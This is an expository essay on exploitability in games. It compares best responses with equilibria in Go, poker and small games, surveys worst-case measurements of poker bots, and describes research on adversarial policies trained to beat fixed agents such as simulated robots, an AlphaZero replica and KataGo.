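Go's place in this scheme depends on its rule about repetition. Lichtenstein and Sipser's *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* proved that the game is PSPACE-hard on an n × n board by converting logical formulas with alternating quantifiers into Go positions. Those positions contain no kos, where players could capture and recapture a single stone forever if no rule prevented it. Japanese rules forbid only the immediate recapture, so longer cycles remain possible. In 1983 Robson used kos to prove that Go under Japanese rules is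 EXPTIME-complete.

The Chinese rules of Go forbid repeating an earlier board position, so every game must end. But deciding who wins may become harder, because the legal moves depend on a history that can be exponentially long. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) proves that deciding whether Black can force a win from a given position is EXPSPACE-complete when the history is supplied as a compact circuit that checks whether a position has already occurred. This puts the problem among the hardest that can be solved with exponential memory. Its complexity is still open when only the position is given, more than 40 years after Robson raised the question.

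These results support the idea that exploiting an agent is easier than solving the game, but they don't prove it. Nearly all researchers believe that NP and PSPACE are different classes, but nobody has proved it. Some NP problems are also very hard in practice, and beating a fixed agent can be one of them, as the resigning Go player suggests. The theorems also concern the worst positions on ever larger boards, whereas people play on boards of a fixed size. Demaine and Hearn report that a computation has already shown that ordinary 8×8 checkers is a draw with optimal play.

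### Simultaneous moves and hidden cards

Players don't need randomness in chess or Go, but in poker or rock-paper-scissors an equilibrium strategy usually has to mix its actions in the right proportions, which makes it harder to find.

The smallest case is a matrix game, in which both players choose at the same moment. The table gives the row player's average score.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
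| Up | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Down | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose the column player chooses Left with probability 0.7. Up then scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and Down scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, so Up is the best response. For a matrix of any size, one pass over the entries gives the expected score of every row, and the row with the highest score is a best response.

An equilibrium strategy has to work against both columns. If x is the probability of playing Up, the row player wants the largest v for which

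0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) ≥ v and 0.2x + 0.6(1 − x) ≥ v.

The solution is x = 0.25 and v = 0.5. The problem is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. A larger game adds a variable for each extra row and a constraint for each extra column. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, so finding an equilibrium in a matrix game takes more computation than finding a best response but is still feasible. The best response is also a poor strategy, because a player who always chooses Up scores only 0.2 once the opponent switches to Right.

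Poker adds several rounds of decisions and hidden cards. Computing an exact best response still takes only one traversal of the game tree, working back from the ends of the game. At each decision, the opponent's fixed policy and its bets so far determine how likely it is to hold each hand. The best response averages over those hands and takes the action with the highest expected value. It can't see the opponent's cards, so it must take the same action in all situations that differ only in those cards.

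An equilibrium algorithm can't finish in a single pass of this kind, because which hands are likely depends on a policy the algorithm is still changing. Counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for poker, goes through the game tree repeatedly and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better so far. Timbers and colleagues ran a version of it for 1,000 iterations in small poker and dice games. Even one traversal takes a lot of computation in big games, and they call it only "(barely) feasible" for limit hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes.

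The computational advantage of finding a best response rather than an equilibrium can shrink when a game is described compactly instead of as an explicit tree. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that even one-player problems with hidden information are PSPACE-complete when described compactly. Finding a best response to a frozen opponent may then be intractable too, at least in the worst case.

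### Building an equilibrium from best responses

If best responses are easier to find, it makes sense to try to build an equilibrium from them. The crudest way is for each player to keep responding to the opponent's latest strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never reaches an equilibrium.

The double oracle algorithm avoids this by keeping a list of earlier strategies for each player, starting with one each. In every round, it finds an equilibrium of the small matrix game in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists. It then searches the full game for a best response to each player's equilibrium strategy and adds these responses to the lists. It stops when neither best response improves on the equilibrium.

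In rock-paper-scissors with both lists starting at rock, the first best response is paper. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability. No reply improves on that, so the algorithm stops. One best response was enough to exploit rock, but finding a strategy that nobody can exploit, and confirming it, took three rounds.

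The algorithm always finishes if the game is finite, because each round before the last adds a new strategy to at least one list. However, Zhang and Sandholm prove that the number of rounds it needs can be exponential in the size of the game's description. In their main example, both players choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The best response to any number below n − 1 is the next number up, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose n − 1.

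If both lists start at 0, double oracle adds 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to the highest number. To keep the game's description short, Zhang and Sandholm have the players choose the binary digits of their numbers one at a time, without seeing each other's choices. Using k digits gives 2^k numbers, but the number of game states grows only in proportion to k. The highest number on either list can rise by at most one per round, so with 20 digits and random starting numbers, the algorithm needs at least about 350,000 rounds on average.

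In the same example, a higher number always beats a lower one, so there are no cycles and each new strategy beats all its predecessors. A rating against those predecessors would rise in every round. Yet every number below the top loses to the next one by the full two points, so a player could make a million real improvements and its exploitability would still stay at the maximum until the last step.

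Zhang and Sandholm also examine a guessing game in which one player picks a string of k binary digits and the other tries to match it. If the first player is frozen and always picks the same string, the second needs only that string to win. The equilibrium is simply to toss a coin for every digit, but double oracle adds only deterministic strategies, so it needs all 2^k strings to reproduce the equilibrium exactly. Double oracle gets close much sooner, with an error of about 1/t after 2t rounds.

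The lower bounds are worst cases, and some of them depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. For zero-sum game trees where both players see everything, the proof relies on an unfavourable start and on the algorithm making the least helpful choice whenever several equilibria or best responses are available. The construction fails if the algorithm adds only responses that improve the score by some minimum amount. Variants of double oracle designed for game trees need a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree for a game like Go is itself too large to search in full.

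Double oracle does much better in practice than in the worst case. According to Zhang and Sandholm, it typically needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to produce strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. Versions that learn approximate best responses with deep reinforcement learning have worked on StarCraft and a form of Stratego. But a hundred rounds still means training a hundred or more approximate best responses, while an attacker has to train only one.

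### Doesn't self-play already remove the easy exploits?

Self-play tends to train away easy exploits, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and idealized versions of it converge to an equilibrium. If that tendency were strong enough, long training would leave only exploits that are very hard to find, and it wouldn't matter that exploits are easier to find than equilibria.

How easy a weakness is to find depends on the opponent looking for it. Self-play removes the weaknesses that a copy of the agent finds while also being trained to play well, but the copy tends to share the agent's misjudgements. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. A Go program may then get stuck judging whether groups of stones are in danger by a method that fails badly when a group forms a ring.

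The copy that a self-play learner trains against also keeps changing. An exploit that takes many thousands of games to learn is useful only if the weakness is still there at the end. Self-play also doesn't reward pursuing an exploit that loses most games while it is being learned, because the learner has to keep playing well against an equally strong opponent. A dedicated adversary trains against a victim that doesn't change, and it can become terrible at Go in general as long as it learns to beat that victim.

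Wang and colleagues add that KataGo had to have weaknesses somewhere, since optimal play in a game as complex as Go is intractable. It was unclear how hard they would be to find. Finding them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which is not trivial but is far less than solving Go would require.

Learning to defend against a fixed attack also takes little computation. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training the victim to resist it, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. But each round removed only the attacks that the victim had trained against, and a newly trained adversary still beat the final version. Because the defender has to deal with every attack, even a small amount of computation per attack may add up to too much.

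### Nearly every imperfect agent is fully exploitable

Another objection is that exploitability is too strict to be useful. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The first is the better player, but both are maximally exploitable.

In a win-or-lose game with perfect information, such as Go with a half-point in the scoring to prevent draws, one colour has a winning strategy from the start, although nobody knows which colour that is in full-sized Go. A deterministic agent playing the other colour loses every game to its best response, as would a perfect player. With the winning colour, the agent either beats every opponent or has at least one losing line, which its best response will play every time.

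The best response therefore scores either 0.5 or 1, averaged over the two colours, so the agent's exploitability is either 0 or 0.5. A superhuman program with one flaw that an opponent can reach has the same exploitability, 0.5, as a beginner. If the game is a draw with perfect play, exploitability can also be 0.25, for an agent that can be beaten when it plays one colour but not the other.

Random play can produce other values. Suppose an agent with the winning colour makes 100 decisions in a game, each with an independent 0.1% chance of giving up the win. A perfect opponent beats it in about 9.5% of those games, so its exploitability is just under 0.05. Strong programs are unlikely to behave like this, because their worst mistakes are systematic. They misjudge a type of position the same way each time, and an opponent that can reach such a position can do so again in the next game.

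So the objection is right about Go and chess. Nobody expects today's programs to play perfectly, so learning that one has an exploitability of 0.5 adds almost no information. The objection matters less in poker, where agents mix their actions and exploitability varies smoothly. For games like Go, Timbers and colleagues propose measuring how difficult an agent is to exploit, for instance by how much training the exploit takes.

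### What an exploit costs

Training-compute robustness, which came up earlier, measures this difficulty. For an agent π and a level p, Tseng and colleagues define it as

R_p(π) = the least computation that trains some σ with w(σ, π) ≥ 1 − p.

The adversary σ may use no more computation per move than π, so it can't win just by computing more. At the 20% level, for example, the adversary has to win at least 80% of its games. The minimum is taken over every training method in some agreed set. The measure assumes that the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but can't read its weights.

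An attack can only give an upper bound on this quantity. Suppose a victim took 10,000 GPU-days to train, and an adversary that took 600 GPU-days wins 80% of their games. The victim's robustness at the 20% level is at most 600 GPU-days, or 6% of its training compute. If somebody later finds a method that needs only 200 GPU-days, the bound drops to 200 although the victim hasn't changed. Even if an attack that uses a lot of compute fails, one that uses less may still succeed.

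Some upper bounds on robustness don't require finding an attack. A copy of the victim wins half its games against it, so robustness at the 50% level can't exceed the compute used to train the victim. An attacker who has the weights can make that copy without any training, which lowers the bound to zero. A win rate only slightly above 50% would therefore be unimpressive unless the adversary took little compute to train.

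Developers often train an adversary starting from an earlier one. Tseng and colleagues include the earlier adversary's training in the total, because leaving it out would understate how much training the attack took. But an attacker needs to do this training only once. After that, anyone with a copy of the adversary can use it to beat the victim without training it further.

The amount of computation needed to beat a system does not by itself distinguish an exploit from ordinary superiority. A new training method might produce a better Go player than KataGo with a fraction of the computation, which would also lower KataGo's training-compute robustness. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call that an attack, since there would be no cycle like the one in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

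Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as the rate at which the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim gets more computation per move. For a set of adversaries, they take the slowest rate. A natural comparison is how fast the victim's win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search is held at a fixed level. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the program is failing to correct a mistake despite having ample time to examine it.

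An agent lacks human robustness if an all-knowing observer could pick moments in its games at which to hand the decision to a human of ordinary skill, who would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The observer picks the moments because the human can't be expected to know in advance where the agent will go wrong, but the human must still find the right move without hindsight. A beginner who avoids a trap only through a bad habit, such as wasting moves to capture stones that are already lost, doesn't count as intentionally doing better.

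A Go program can lose every game to a stronger program and still meet this standard, as long as no ordinary player could have helped it avoid those losses. The programs that Tseng and colleagues tested failed even the weakest version of the standard, because an amateur could avoid the decisive blunders almost every time. Their definition also specifies which opponents count, since a sufficiently contrived opponent would make any program fail. Their example is a much stronger program that resigns if it detects a human helping the other side.

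## Exact measurement in poker and small games

Researchers have computed exact best responses to agents that play two-player limit Texas hold'em, which nobody can do for Go programs. Some of these agents had also entered competitions, so they have both match results and exact worst-case losses.

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages, and the players bet before the first stage and after each stage. In the limit version, every bet has a fixed size. Before seeing any cards, one player puts a big blind into the pot and the other a small blind, half as large. They swap blinds after every hand.

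Researchers report results in milliblinds per hand, where a milliblind is one thousandth of a big blind. An agent that folds every hand loses 1,000 milliblinds when it posts the big blind and 500 when it posts the small blind, an average of 750. Professionals' rule of thumb is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50. Since the players swap roles, the game value is zero, and an agent's exploitability is what a best response wins from it per hand.

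In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) calculated the exploitability of several trivial agents. Always calling is exploitable for 1,163 milliblinds per hand, always raising for 3,698, and calling half the time and raising half the time for 2,407. All three are more exploitable than folding every hand, which is exploitable for 750.

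### Seventy-six days of computing

Computing a best response takes only one traversal of the game tree, but limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, so the traversal would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues made the computation feasible with four changes to the method.

The biggest speedup came from traversing the game as a spectator sees it, with the bets and shared cards but no private cards. At each point in this public tree, a player has up to 1,326 possible hands. The usual method looks up the tested agent's probabilities separately for each hand the best response might hold. But the agent can't see that hand, so its probabilities don't change and one lookup is enough. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

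They also sped up the comparison of hands at the end of the game. Comparing every possible hand with every opposing hand takes steps proportional to the square of the number of hands. If the program first sorts the hands by strength, it can go through the list once, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent has a weaker, equal or stronger hand. It then corrects the totals for opposing hands that are impossible because they share a card with its own. This gives the same answer 7.7 times faster.

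The program also examines fewer suits. A two of hearts and a two of spades are equivalent until other cards make one suit more useful, so the program examines only one of them. This makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. Finally, the game splits into 24,570 parts after the first shared cards, and computers can work on them separately. Each part takes about four and a half minutes, so the whole calculation takes 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72. The result is exact apart from rounding.

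Finding an equilibrium took far more computation. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues published Cepheus, a program that essentially solved limit hold'em. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that the computation took over 900 processor-years and the resulting strategy takes up 11 terabytes. That is more than 4,000 times the computation for one best response. The ratio is rough because the processors came from different years, but it gives a numerical example of the theoretical argument that one winning reply is easier to find than a strategy nobody can beat.

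### The 2010 competition

Until then, the Annual Computer Poker Competition had judged its entrants only by their match results. With the help of the agents' developers, Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of seven entrants from 2010. The middle column below shows each agent's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked agent, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Agent | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
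|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, although neither could beat it. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by 9 milliblinds per hand and GS6.IRO lost by 37, yet PULPO was more exploitable than GS6.IRO. PULPO also won that year's bankroll event, which rewards agents for their total winnings against all other entrants. Unlike the other six agents, PULPO wasn't designed to approximate an equilibrium. It always took the same action in the same situation, which made it easier to exploit but helped it win more from weak opponents.

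The two orders partly agree. Littlerock comes last in both, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical orders. Two random orders of seven agents would agree at least this well about one time in twenty. So match results carried some information about exploitability, but they didn't identify the least exploitable agent. Some agents whose match results were within 10 milliblinds of each other differed in exploitability by more than 250 milliblinds.

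An actual opponent might never win these amounts. The best response depends on the agent's complete strategy, and Johanson and colleagues think an adversary who doesn't know that strategy is unlikely to win as much as 135 milliblinds per hand from the least exploitable agent. Exploitability doesn't measure how long such an adversary would need to learn to exploit the agent.

Polaris, another program from this period, had weaknesses that its human opponents didn't find. In 2008 it became the first program to defeat professionals in a meaningful match of limit hold'em, according to Lisý and Bowling. Johanson and colleagues later computed the exploitability of each of its five strategies and got values from 227 to 264 milliblinds per hand. A best response to any one of them would therefore win more than four times what a professional hopes to win.

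### Training in a simplified game

Most of these agents had never trained on the full game. Equilibrium algorithms need memory for every situation a player can face, and nobody had met that requirement for limit hold'em before Cepheus. Developers instead trained agents on an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical.

One common method ranks all possible deals by how strong they make a player's hand and divides them into equal-sized buckets. The agent must play every hand in a bucket the same way, so with few buckets it may have to bet a mediocre pair exactly as it bets a slightly better one. Developers solve this smaller game and use its solution in the real one, hoping the simplification does little harm.

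The usual solver is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which makes repeated passes through the game tree. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) note in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* that CFR resembles self-play, because it keeps one strategy for each player and improves the two against each other. Over many iterations, the average of each player's strategies approaches an equilibrium of whatever game the algorithm is solving.

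Measured exploitability therefore falls towards zero in the abstract game, but it can rise in the full game. Johanson and colleagues (2011) ran CFR for billions of iterations on two abstractions of the same size and computed the full-game exploitability along the way. Full-game exploitability dropped quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. They call this a form of overfitting, since the agent trains on the abstract game.

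Abstract exploitability measures a strategy against its worst-case opponent, but only among opponents that use the same buckets. In the real game, an opponent can distinguish hands that the abstraction merges, and training never includes such an opponent. Because abstract exploitability leaves out these worst opponents, it can mislead in the same way as a rating, which averages over opponents.

Polaris shows that a strategy can be worse in the abstract game but less exploitable in the full game. One of its five strategies was an ordinary equilibrium of its abstract game and was exploitable for 235 milliblinds in the full game. Another was trained in the same abstraction, but with 7% added to the winner's payoff in every hand. This bonus makes an agent more aggressive and should be a mistake, yet the strategy's exploitability was lower, at 227. In a newer abstraction, a 4% bonus lowered exploitability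 from 267 to 261. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the distortion may hide some of the errors that the abstraction causes.

Playing strength and worst-case performance can improve together. Earlier work on toy poker games had found cases in which a finer abstraction made the resulting strategy much more exploitable, but in limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that larger abstractions consistently gave less exploitable agents across the four abstraction methods they tried. The University of Alberta's competition entries also became less exploitable from 2007 to 2010 as their abstractions grew, and larger abstractions seem to have driven much of the improvement in competition results too.

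### Training against a best response

Johanson and colleagues (2012) removed the overfitting by changing the opponent. In their algorithm, CFR-BR, one player still uses an abstraction and learns by CFR, while the other uses the full game and always plays a best response to the first player's current strategy.

The two players solve a game in which only one of them has to use buckets. In an equilibrium of that game, that player's strategy is the least exploitable one the buckets allow, because otherwise the player could do better by switching. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

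Computing a full best response would take 76 processor-days at every iteration. CFR-BR avoids this by drawing one set of early shared cards at random and computing the best response only for the part of the game that follows them. For the betting before those cards, the second player also learns a strategy by regret minimization. The players still converge to the same kind of equilibrium with high probability.

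Johanson and colleagues report that CFR-BR found "dramatically better" approximations to an equilibrium than CFR did with the same abstraction, and they used it to produce the least exploitable limit hold'em strategy reported up to that time. The abstraction therefore allowed better strategies than the ones ordinary CFR found.

This need not help in a match. CFR-BR prepares an agent for an opponent that can exploit every detail of its strategy, but the other entrants in a competition mostly use abstractions too. An agent trained by ordinary CFR against an opponent with the same buckets may be better suited to these entrants, and so should sometimes beat the less exploitable CFR-BR agent head to head. PULPO's success shows that competitions can reward an agent that is more exploitable but better suited to the other entrants.

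### No-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any number of their remaining chips. The version used in the competition has more than 10^160 decision points, against about 10^14 in limit hold'em, so computing an exact best response isn't feasible. Lisý and Bowling therefore used a substitute that takes little computation, which they call local best response.

Local best response needs access to the tested agent's strategy. It first treats every hand the agent could hold as equally likely. After each of the agent's actions, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hand by the chance that the agent would have taken that action with it. It then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead, assuming that the agent may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody bets again.

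Let P be the pot, c the amount needed to call, and w the chance of winning if the hand goes to the end. Calling is worth

U(call) = w · P − (1 − w) · c.

For a bet of size a, let f be the chance that the agent folds, and w′ the chance of winning against the hands it doesn't fold. Betting is worth

U(bet) = f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + a) − (1 − w′) · (c + a)].

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and w is 0.6. Checking is worth 6 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the agent fold 40% of the time and w′ is 0.5, the bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 7 big blinds, so local best response bets.

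These rules define a legal poker strategy, so its average winnings against the agent are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling played 100,000 hands per test. With the largest set of bet sizes, 1,000 hands took up to eight hours, so a full test could take roughly a month on one processor core.

The test covered the second- and third-placed agents from the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1, and two older versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean. The table gives local best response's winnings in milliblinds per hand. In the last two columns, local best response only checked or called in the first two betting rounds.

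| Agent | Fold and call only | Plus pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

Allowing for sampling error, Lisý and Bowling conclude that each of these agents is exploitable for more than 3,180 milliblinds per hand. Folding every hand would lose less than a quarter of that. Yet in the 2016 competition, the margin in each match between the top three agents was less than 24 milliblinds per hand. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, wasn't ready for testing before the paper's deadline, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had removed much of its randomness to fit the competition's disk limit.

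Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but it lost more to local best response. This doesn't prove that Slumbot is more exploitable, because both losses are only lower bounds on exploitability, and Act1 may have weaknesses that local best response misses. The evidence that worst-case losses exceed match margins is much stronger than the evidence about which agent is more exploitable.

Results against Slumbot also show how much such a bound depends on the attacker. When local best response could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won 763 milliblinds per hand. When it waited until the third round to bet, it won 3,763. Its look-ahead is greedy, so it makes large early bets that often cause Slumbot to fold before putting much money in the pot.

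Lisý and Bowling's clearest demonstration used another agent, which distinguished every hand but considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. Local best response, limited to the same bets, lost to it by 536 milliblinds per hand. An exact best response, which was feasible to compute for this smaller game, won 90. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 from the same agent, which had no good way to interpret bets outside its training. The agent was therefore extremely exploitable in the game people actually play, despite being close to unexploitable in the game it had trained on.

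### Exact results in small games since 2025

Recent papers mostly compute exploitability in games far smaller than hold'em, where the calculation is quick enough to repeat for many versions of an agent. The usual games are Kuhn poker (three cards), Leduc poker (six cards and two betting rounds), and Liar's dice (in which players make claims about dice they hide from each other).

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite the code of a tree-search program and kept the versions that won more, without considering exploitability. They then rated the resulting programs against 15 established search methods on more than 400 games, using a rating system that allows for cycles, and computed exploitability in the three small games.

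The new search code did better than the AlphaZero-style reference search on both rating and exploitability. It had the highest average rating on the 50 training games, at 509.3 against 503.9 for the reference search, and it ranked above that search in about 65% of the games. It was also less exploitable in all three small games. In Leduc poker, it was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than the reference search was with 1,000.

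Adding a component that guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's dice. Li and colleagues explain that a worst-case opponent can act deceptively to mislead the guesses. The component came from the same process that selected for winning, and presumably it helped against opponents that weren't trying to deceive it.

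*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) also found that the measures agree. Its agent, LAMIR, learns a simplified model of a game and uses it to plan during play. The paper compares LAMIR with RNaD, a self-play method used in a strong program for the board game Stratego. In small versions of two bidding games, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD as long as its model could distinguish enough situations. In larger versions of one of them, the card game Goofspiel, LAMIR's average win rate against RNaD was between 54% and 80%. But those versions are too large to compute exploitability exactly, so no single game in the comparison has both measurements. LAMIR's worst-case advantage may disappear in the larger versions, where its model has to merge many more situations.

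An agent can also become more exploitable on purpose. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the agent starts from an equilibrium strategy and moves away from it to win more from an opponent that plays badly. It builds a cautious model of the opponent from the actions it has seen, then solves a version of the game in which the opponent follows this model with probability p and can otherwise play anything. Before using the resulting strategy, the agent computes an exact best response to it and rejects the strategy if its exploitability exceeds a set limit.

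At p = 0, the result is the equilibrium strategy, and as p approaches 1, it approaches a best response to the opponent model. Against one opponent in Leduc poker, p = 0.5 gave 46% of the best response's extra winnings with 6% of its exploitability. So an agent can sometimes win much more from a weak opponent at little risk, but the risk depends heavily on the method. A simpler method, which switches at random between the equilibrium strategy and a best response, had an exploitability of 2.04 with the same opponent model and the same p, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's agent.

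### Breaking even against an equilibrium

In small games, researchers can also play an agent against a computed equilibrium strategy, though this may not be a good test of its worst case. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses this test. Its agent trains in a league that keeps the past versions with the highest Elo ratings, and also against deliberately weak opponents. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from the weak opponents, twice as much as an agent trained in the league alone, and came close to breaking even against the equilibrium strategy. Murgoci and colleagues take the near-even result as a sign that the agent gained the extra winnings without losing basic strength.

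Kuhn poker shows why such a test can't bound exploitability. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of one jack, one queen and one king. Either player may bet one more chip, and the other must then call or fold. When both play perfectly, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

Suppose the second player is too cautious and bets or calls only with the king. This player still wins exactly 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against an equilibrium first player. The first player's equilibrium strategy makes bluffing with the jack worth the same on average as checking, and calling with the queen worth the same as folding.

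The first player's best response is to bet with the jack, which wins one chip if the opponent has the queen and loses two if the opponent has the king, for an average of −0.5. With the queen, the first player checks and folds to any bet, winning one chip from the jack and losing one to the king, for an average of 0. With the king, the first player wins one chip against either card. The three cards are equally likely, so the best response wins an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. The cautious player's exploitability in this seat is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 of a chip.

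Testing an agent against an equilibrium opponent can reveal some blunders, such as folding the king, but it can't reveal that the agent bluffs or calls too rarely. Similarly, playing the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors can't reveal from the results that an opponent always plays rock.

### From poker to Go

The hold'em results are exact worst-case values for agents that serious teams built to win, so the gap between match results and exploitability occurs in real programs as well as invented examples. They don't establish that Go programs have weaknesses of the same kind or size. The same calculation would be much harder for Go, which has more than 10^150 times as many states as limit hold'em. The shortcuts that made it feasible for hold'em depend mostly on hidden cards and interchangeable suits, whereas rotating and reflecting a Go board reduces the number of positions by a factor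 of eight at most.

Some causes of exploitability in poker also have no direct counterpart in Go. The cautious Kuhn player loses because it bluffs and calls in the wrong proportions, but perfect play in Go doesn't require any randomness. Lisý and Bowling trace most of the losses in their tests to merging different hands into buckets. A Go program receives the whole board and isn't told to treat any two positions as the same. Its neural network still has to generalize to new positions, though, and it may evaluate two positions alike when only one of them is safe. An opponent could exploit that error much as a poker player exploits a badly chosen bucket. The poker calculations make this plausible, but only tests on Go programs can show whether it happens.

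## Adversaries trained to beat one fixed agent

When an agent's exploitability cannot be calculated exactly, the evidence comes from adversaries trained to beat a frozen copy of the agent. In the main experiments, the targets were simulated robots, a replica of AlphaZero, and KataGo.

### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked humanoid figures that play two-player games in a physics simulator. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims came from an earlier project, whose developers trained them by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Training took 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, with the agents choosing an action at each one.

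Each adversary played one frozen victim. It could observe the victim's actions but had no access to the victim's network, and its only reward came at the end of the game. Training lasted 20 million timesteps, 1.5% to 3% of the victim's training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the original project's blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

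To check whether any strange behaviour would have this effect, Gleave and colleagues also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games against the runner. But in a penalty shoot-out game they sometimes won 30% to 50%, so some of the victims there were vulnerable to almost any unfamiliar behaviour.

A second test blinded the runner by giving its network a fixed value for the blocker's position. The normal blocker then won 78% of games, up from 47%, but the blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary was therefore useless at blocking, and had won only because of how the runner's network responded to the adversary's position.

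The method worked less well in a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The method also did poorly in a version with four-legged figures, where the victim receives fewer numbers describing its opponent's body.

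The 86% result can't be converted directly into a measure of exploitability, because the runner and blocker have different tasks and the game's value is unknown. But self-play had not reached an equilibrium, because if it had, no other blocker could have won more than the usual blocker's 47% against that runner.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first one had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

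Attacks on these victims are weak evidence about programs like KataGo. Wang and colleagues note that the victims played below human level, and that an adversary in such a simulator can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. Go involves no physical movement, and a Go program can use search to check its network's initial output.

### A replica of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues applied the idea to board games. They trained their adversary with AlphaZero's own procedure, except that its tree search took the opponent's replies from the victim's policy. In the 2020 version of the work, training ran for one day on Google's TPU chips, with 64 playing the games and four more training the network.

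The Go victim in that version was a strong program. Its network alone won every game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The adversary still learned to beat it at every search setting tested, but it took much longer to find the exploit when the victim searched more.

The exploit depended on how computers score Go. Human players first agree which stones can't be saved and remove them, but most computer Go environments count the board as it stands. The victim passed in positions that it evaluated as won, and the adversary then won on the count. Timbers and colleagues guess that the victim had seen such boards only early in self-play and later forgot that they are scored as losses.

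In a later version of the work, Wang and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero. They report that the adversary won 90% of Go games when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move.

It is uncertain whether the replica was superhuman at 800 visits, because it had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating by adding up Elo gaps from programs of known strength. Starting from GNU Go gave 3,174, roughly the level of the world's 300th-best player. Starting from Pachi gave 3,419 or 3,813, depending on Pachi's search setting, while the best human at the time had 3,845. A chain through earlier versions of AlphaGo put the replica slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. These estimates for the same program at the same setting differ by up to 639 points, which is a good reason to distrust long chains of Elo gaps.

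### How the attack on KataGo works

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because it was a harder target. In a 2023 conference talk, they estimated that KataGo would beat AlphaZero about 98% of the time, even assuming the highest of the AlphaZero ratings above.

Their attacker can run KataGo's network but not read its weights, which they call gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. During games, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

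The adversary's network starts with random weights and is small, needing about 1/48 as much computation per position as the KataGo network it attacks.

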